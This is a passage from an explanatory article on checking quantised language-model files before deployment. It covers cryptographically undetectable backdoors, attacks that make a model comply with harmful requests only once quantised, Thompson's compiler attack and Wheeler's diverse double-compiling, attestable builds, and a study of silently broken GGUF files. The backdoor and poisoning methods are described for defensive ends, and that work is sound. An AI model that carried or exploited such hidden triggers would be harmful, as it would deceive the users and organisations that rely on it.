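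### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanners also have mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of backdoor that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is, roughly, one that finishes in a realistic time.

The first kind of backdoor works with any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model answers them normally. The attacker has the private key, so they can make small changes to an input to give it a valid signature and get whatever answer they want. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the added check.

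The second kind stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a secret pattern that looks random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, and that is related to the problems some modern encryption relies on.

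Both results assume that the attacker controls the training. They also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure, which nobody has proved. The second proof covers simple networks, not large language models like Heron. An attacker who only poisons a few web pages has much less control than one who trains the whole model, and may well leave traces that a scanner can find. But a clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however good the scanner is.

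### Testing the quantised version

Tests of the full-precision Heron can't reveal behaviour that exists only in the four-bit file, so the company with 500 laptops has to test the file it will use. Testing one quantised type doesn't cover the others. Dardini and colleagues found that whether an attack survived a change of quantiser depended on the method and the model, not just on the number of bits.

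Quantised files can also be faulty without an attack. Liu and Tsai cite a study that ran 327 GGUF files and found that some official ones had defects that gave no warning.

A good start is to run the same prompts through the full-precision and quantised versions and compare the answers. This would quickly expose the McDonald's attack. A model that refuses 24% of harmless requests, as Llama 3.1 8B did, has a 94% chance of refusing at least one of ten. Insecure code is harder to notice because it often works normally, so the company would need to run a code analyser on the answers.

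General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. In another experiment in *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues altered four small chat models so that they would comply with harmful requests once quantised. The original models complied with 6% to 20% of these requests, and the altered models complied with 75% to 94% after quantisation. Yet their scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, changed by less than two percentage points.

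Even careful testing can miss a backdoor that needs both quantisation and a trigger, like those in the image classifiers that Li and colleagues studied. Scanning the quantised file as well may help, but the scanner's error rates may differ from those at full precision. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that quantisation can weaken backdoor defences, and that how much depends on the dataset.

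The company should therefore test the exact file whose hash it plans to pin, with the same chat template, adapter and program that its staff will use. If any of these changes, it should run the tests again.

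## What an independent check requires

A second check adds evidence only if it is unlikely to miss an attack for the same reason as the first. The company with 500 laptops could hash, rebuild and test its copy of Heron and still miss an attack if all those checks relied on the same compromised program or web page.

### What the checker and publisher should not share

| Shared item | What could go wrong |
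|---|---|
| Organisation | One manager, or one stolen account, could change both the file and the result of the check |
| Source of the expected hash | An attacker who replaces the file could also replace the hash beside it |
| Toolchain (converter, compiler and libraries) | A compromised tool could produce the same bad file twice |
| Hardware | Flawed processor firmware could affect both machines |
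| Incentive | A checker whom the publisher pays for each approval loses money by reporting a problem |

Few checkers are independent in all five ways, and outsiders often can't tell which ones are. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can't easily find out whether the people who rebuild a program share a weakness, such as the same backdoored firmware.

Suppose an attacker has altered a llama.cpp release so that its quantiser changes a few weights whenever the model is Heron. The volunteer uses that release to make the GGUF file. The company rebuilds the file with the same release, because the volunteer's record names it, and gets identical bytes. A university later does the same. The three files match, but this shows only that the volunteer used the release named in the record. Neither check can detect the attack, because both use the altered release,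 so the second check adds nothing to the first for this purpose.

If each converter has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, two unrelated converters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being compromised. If everyone uses the same converter, the risk stays at 1 in 100 however many people repeat the check. Even separate tools may have related faults. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

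The company can't just switch to a different quantiser, because that would probably choose different scales and produce different bytes. It could write its own program to check that each quantised weight is close to the original, which would catch crude tampering but could miss small changes that matter. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* describes how slightly changing the weights for one word made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The paper's statistical tests did not detect the change. An exact rebuild would have detected it, but that requires the same quantising code. The company can still vary how it compiles that code.

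### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could hide an attack that appears in no source code:

1. He changed the source of the C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program.
2. He made a further change so that the compiler inserted both changes whenever it compiled itself.
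3. He compiled this source, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source.

Every later version of the compiler would contain the attack, although anyone who read its source would find nothing wrong. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. In 2009, researchers found Win32.Induc, a virus that infected compilers for the Delphi language and, through them, the programs they compiled.

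Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from its own source:

1. The checker compiles the suspect's source with the second compiler. The resulting program has different bytes from the suspect, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. The checker uses this new program to compile the same source again.
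3. The checker compares the result with the suspect, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler matches its source, it and the new program should produce the same output from the same input, so the two files will match. If the suspect contains Thompson's attack, it has extra code that the other file lacks. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large GCC compiler and a small one with a deliberately inserted attack, which the test detected.

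The second compiler can be slow, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this job. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection, and each further test with another compiler makes that harder. But a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code. Hugenroth and colleagues also note that the method provides no way to get a trustworthy second compiler, or a trustworthy machine to run it on.

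The company can use the same idea by compiling llama.cpp's quantiser with two different compilers. The resulting programs will differ, but with floating-point contraction off they should produce the same GGUF file. Liu and Tsai's matching builds on Arm and x86 were in effect such a test, because one used clang and the other GCC. If only one compiler had altered the weights, the files would have differed. The test would not have detected malicious code in llama.cpp's source, because that code would have affected both files.

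### Why several rebuilders are better than one

If every honest build produces the same file, one rebuilder who follows the recipe can expose a false file. Other people don't have to trust that rebuilder, because they can repeat the build and see the mismatch themselves. Liu and Tsai therefore consider additional rebuilders useful for reliability but unnecessary for their security argument.

An independent check assumes that at least one rebuilder is honest, but users can't tell which one. If a download program requires only one matching report, an attacker has to bribe or hack only one rebuilder. If it requires matching reports from three, the attacker must compromise all three or exploit a weakness they share. Having several rebuilders also helps when one goes offline or makes a mistake.

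A false report of a match is more dangerous than a false report of a mismatch, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. A single reported mismatch should therefore delay approval until others have repeated the rebuild. A malicious rebuilder could use this rule to hold up good files, but others could usually disprove the false report with a few hours of computing.

Liu and Tsai propose that rebuilders sign their results and publish them in a transparency log. The publisher or hub then can't quietly delete an embarrassing report. A dishonest log operator might still show different entries to different people, so Hugenroth and colleagues rely on independent witnesses to check the log for consistency. Rebuilders can still withhold their findings, so users should treat a missing report as an absence of evidence.

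### Using hardware to vouch for a build

Some files are impossible or too expensive to rebuild exactly. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists what a rebuilder needs: the full set of tools, a process that gives the same output every time, and about as much computing power as the original build. An attestable build avoids these requirements by using a processor's security features to record what happened during the original build. In the design by Hugenroth and colleagues:

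1. A protected virtual machine starts from a public image.
2. It downloads the source and records its hash before running any of the project's code.
3. It builds the program in a sandbox, so that a malicious build script can't change the recorded hash.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the machine's image, the source and the finished file.
5. The build service adds the statement to a transparency log, where users can check it.

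The team built 11 programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had made reproducible. The builds took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server, 1 hour 34 minutes in protected machines and 2 hours 14 minutes with a stricter sandbox. Starting each protected machine added about 42 seconds. The team did not test quantisation, but a volunteer could use the same approach for it.

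| | Re-derivation | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| What users rely on | An honest rebuilder and sound tools | The hardware maker, the machine's image and sound tools |
| Must repeated builds give identical files? | Yes | No |
| Can the source stay private? | Only if the rebuilder keeps it secret | Yes |
| Cost for another person to check | A full rebuild | Checking a signature and a few hashes |

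Re-derivation is better for Heron because the inputs are public and the work is practical. Attestation is more useful when a GPU quantiser doesn't give repeatable results or a company wants to keep its source weights private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version of attestation for private software, where an outside checker receives signed hashes but never the source or the finished program.

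Hugenroth and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the hardware's signature, but the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks extracted signing keys from some processors. The proposed remedy is to withdraw files built on compromised hardware and rebuild them on newer machines, which works only after someone discovers that the keys were stolen.

The two methods can also support each other. If protected machines from three hardware makers all produce the same file, users are safe from a hardware backdoor as long as at least one maker is trustworthy, even if users don't know which one. *Kettle* (2026), another system for attested builds, makes its own releases reproducible so that users can check the tool that records the evidence. Tinfoil says anyone can rebuild its attested virtual machine image byte for byte.

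### Exact copies that don't work

Neither method shows that a correctly made file works well. Patodiya (2026, *Broken on Arrival*) tested 327 GGUF files, 305 from Ollama's official library and 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. The official files were all the eligible builds, up to 8 gigabytes each, from 15 groups of models that could write code.

Patodiya first tested each model on 15 short Python tasks, chosen because 23 working versions of one model family had solved them all. If a file solved two or fewer while higher-precision versions of the same model did well, Patodiya ran it on all 164 tasks in a standard benchmark. Seven official files (2.3%) failed this fuller test. Six solved none of the tasks and one solved six. The failing models still produced text at normal speed, and a user would have seen no error message. When asked for a one-line function, one replied with a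 stream of unrelated words.

Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights. All five rebuilds matched the official files tensor for tensor, so the files were correct derivations that didn't work. The main causes of failure in the study were:

| Problem | Files | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two- or three-bit quantisation without an importance matrix | 5 official | A matrix clearly improved four of them |
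| Unknown | 2 official | Patodiya did not rebuild these |
| Missing chat template | 2 community | With the right template, scores rose from 16 and 18 to 98 and 101 out of 164 |
| Poor results even at full precision | 12 official, not counted in the seven | The files lacked a tokenizer setting, but so did some files that worked |

With an importance matrix, three of the four failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113. The same recipe without a matrix worked on the smaller 1.5-billion-weight model, so a registry can't predict failures from the recipe alone.

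All seven failures were among the 48 official two- or three-bit files of models with at most 4 billion weights, a failure rate of 14.6%. Heron is much larger and uses about four bits, so it is less likely to fail in this way. The study tested only Python programming, so a file that passed could still do badly at something else. Patodiya checked 66 of the files that had passed and found none that failed almost completely, but a sample of that size can't rule out a few more failures among the rest.

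The first version of the study called the five rebuilt files defective conversions, and Liu and Tsai cited that finding. Patodiya had compared them with another publisher's files, which were made with an importance matrix, and mistook the difference in recipe for damage. An outside reader reproduced one failure on a different kind of machine and suggested that the missing matrix was the cause. Rebuilding with the original recipe then corrected the diagnosis.

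Patodiya also found the failing Phi-3.5 file in three other places on Hugging Face, under unrelated names. Two of the copies were identical byte for byte, and the third had the same tensors. Someone who compared these four files might think that several publishers had independently reached the same result.

### Accepting Heron, step by step

Before the company puts Heron on its laptops, an administrator works through eight steps. The costs are rough estimates for the 40-gigabyte file.

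| Step | Question it answers | Cost | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the expected hash by a separate route | Prepares for "Is it unaltered?" | Minutes, if the volunteer has signed a record | Contact the volunteer another way and leave the file unopened |
| 2. Hash the file before parsing it | Is it unaltered? | 80 seconds at 500 megabytes a second | Download it once more, then report the mismatch |
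| 3. Parse it in isolation | Is it safe to open? | An hour to set up, then minutes | Reject the file and keep a copy for investigation |
| 4. Inspect the metadata and template | Is it correctly derived, and could the template cause bad behaviour? | About half an hour | Reject unexplained changes, or use the developer's template |
| 5. Re-derive the file | Is it correctly derived? | Several hours and about 360 gigabytes of disk space | Try other likely build environments, then reject the volunteer's file |
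| 6. Test its behaviour | Does it behave well? | Several days and some rented GPUs | Try another quantisation, or reject Heron if the original also fails |
| 7. Sign the result | None, but it records the answers | Minutes | Leave it unsigned and finish the missing step |
| 8. Approve the pin | None, but it puts the decision into effect | An hour, plus time to test the new system image | Keep the old pin |

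For step 1, the administrator takes the hash from the volunteer's signed record and checks the signature with a public key that the company saved earlier. Hashing comes before parsing because a hashing program doesn't interpret the file, so malformed metadata can't exploit the program.

In step 3, the administrator opens the file on a machine with no network access or stored passwords, using the same version of llama.cpp that the laptops will run. A separate program checks the file against the GGUF specification. If llama.cpp crashes, the administrator shouldn't keep trying other programs until one accepts the file. Opening the file without trouble is useful evidence, but not proof, that it is harmless.

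The chat template should match the developer's. If the company replaces it, the replacement needs to be pinned separately, because otherwise someone could change the template without changing the GGUF file's hash.

For step 5, a colleague separately downloads the developer's 140-gigabyte checkpoint, which takes about 19 minutes on a one-gigabit connection, and verifies its signature. The colleague then converts and quantises it with the volunteer's recipe and importance matrix, ideally using a different compiler. If no likely environment reproduces the volunteer's file, the company can start again with the file it has just made.

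If the company relied only on the file it made itself, an attacker would need to compromise only the company's tools. Requiring that file to match one made separately means the attacker has to compromise both processes to get a tampered file accepted. Wheeler gives a similar reason for using a trusted compiler to check another compiler rather than replace it.

The company tests the model after re-deriving the file, so that staff don't spend days testing the wrong one. They compare the quantised model with the full-precision original on the kinds of work they do, and can also run a backdoor scanner.

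The signed result should list the file's hash, the tool versions, what each test found and which steps the administrator skipped. The second person who approves any change to the pin should read this result first, and should be free to refuse without missing a deadline or losing a bonus.

### Who could pay for checking

Computing costs are small compared with staff time. The cloud machine that Hugenroth and colleagues used for small builds cost about $0.34 an hour, so a whole day would cost about $8, plus storage and download charges. A similar machine could probably rebuild Heron's file within a day.

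Hubs are well placed to pay for the first round of tests. Patodiya's 15-task test typically took about 30 seconds per file on one consumer GPU, so testing all 305 official files would take a few hours, not counting downloads. Yet in October 2026, Ollama's library still offered the five rebuilt files, unchanged and without a warning. A hub also has a commercial reason to avoid bad news about its own files, so someone else should repeat some of the tests.

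Large companies already have a reason to check the models they use, and they could publish their signed results at little extra cost. Foundations or governments could pay for rebuilds of the most popular models. The fee should be the same whether the rebuilder reports a match or a mismatch.

Someone with one laptop can't reasonably do all eight steps for a 70-billion-weight model. They can keep their software up to date, download a fixed revision from a publisher with a good record, check its hash against a separate source and compare the chat template with the developer's. They can also try a dozen tasks whose answers they know. This is especially worthwhile for a small model stored at two or three bits per weight. Rebuilding is more realistic for small models, since a checkpoint with 1.5 billion weights is only about 3 gigabytes. For Heron, the user could look for a published rebuild by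 someone unconnected with the volunteer. If there isn't one, they should keep passwords and private documents out of the model's reach.
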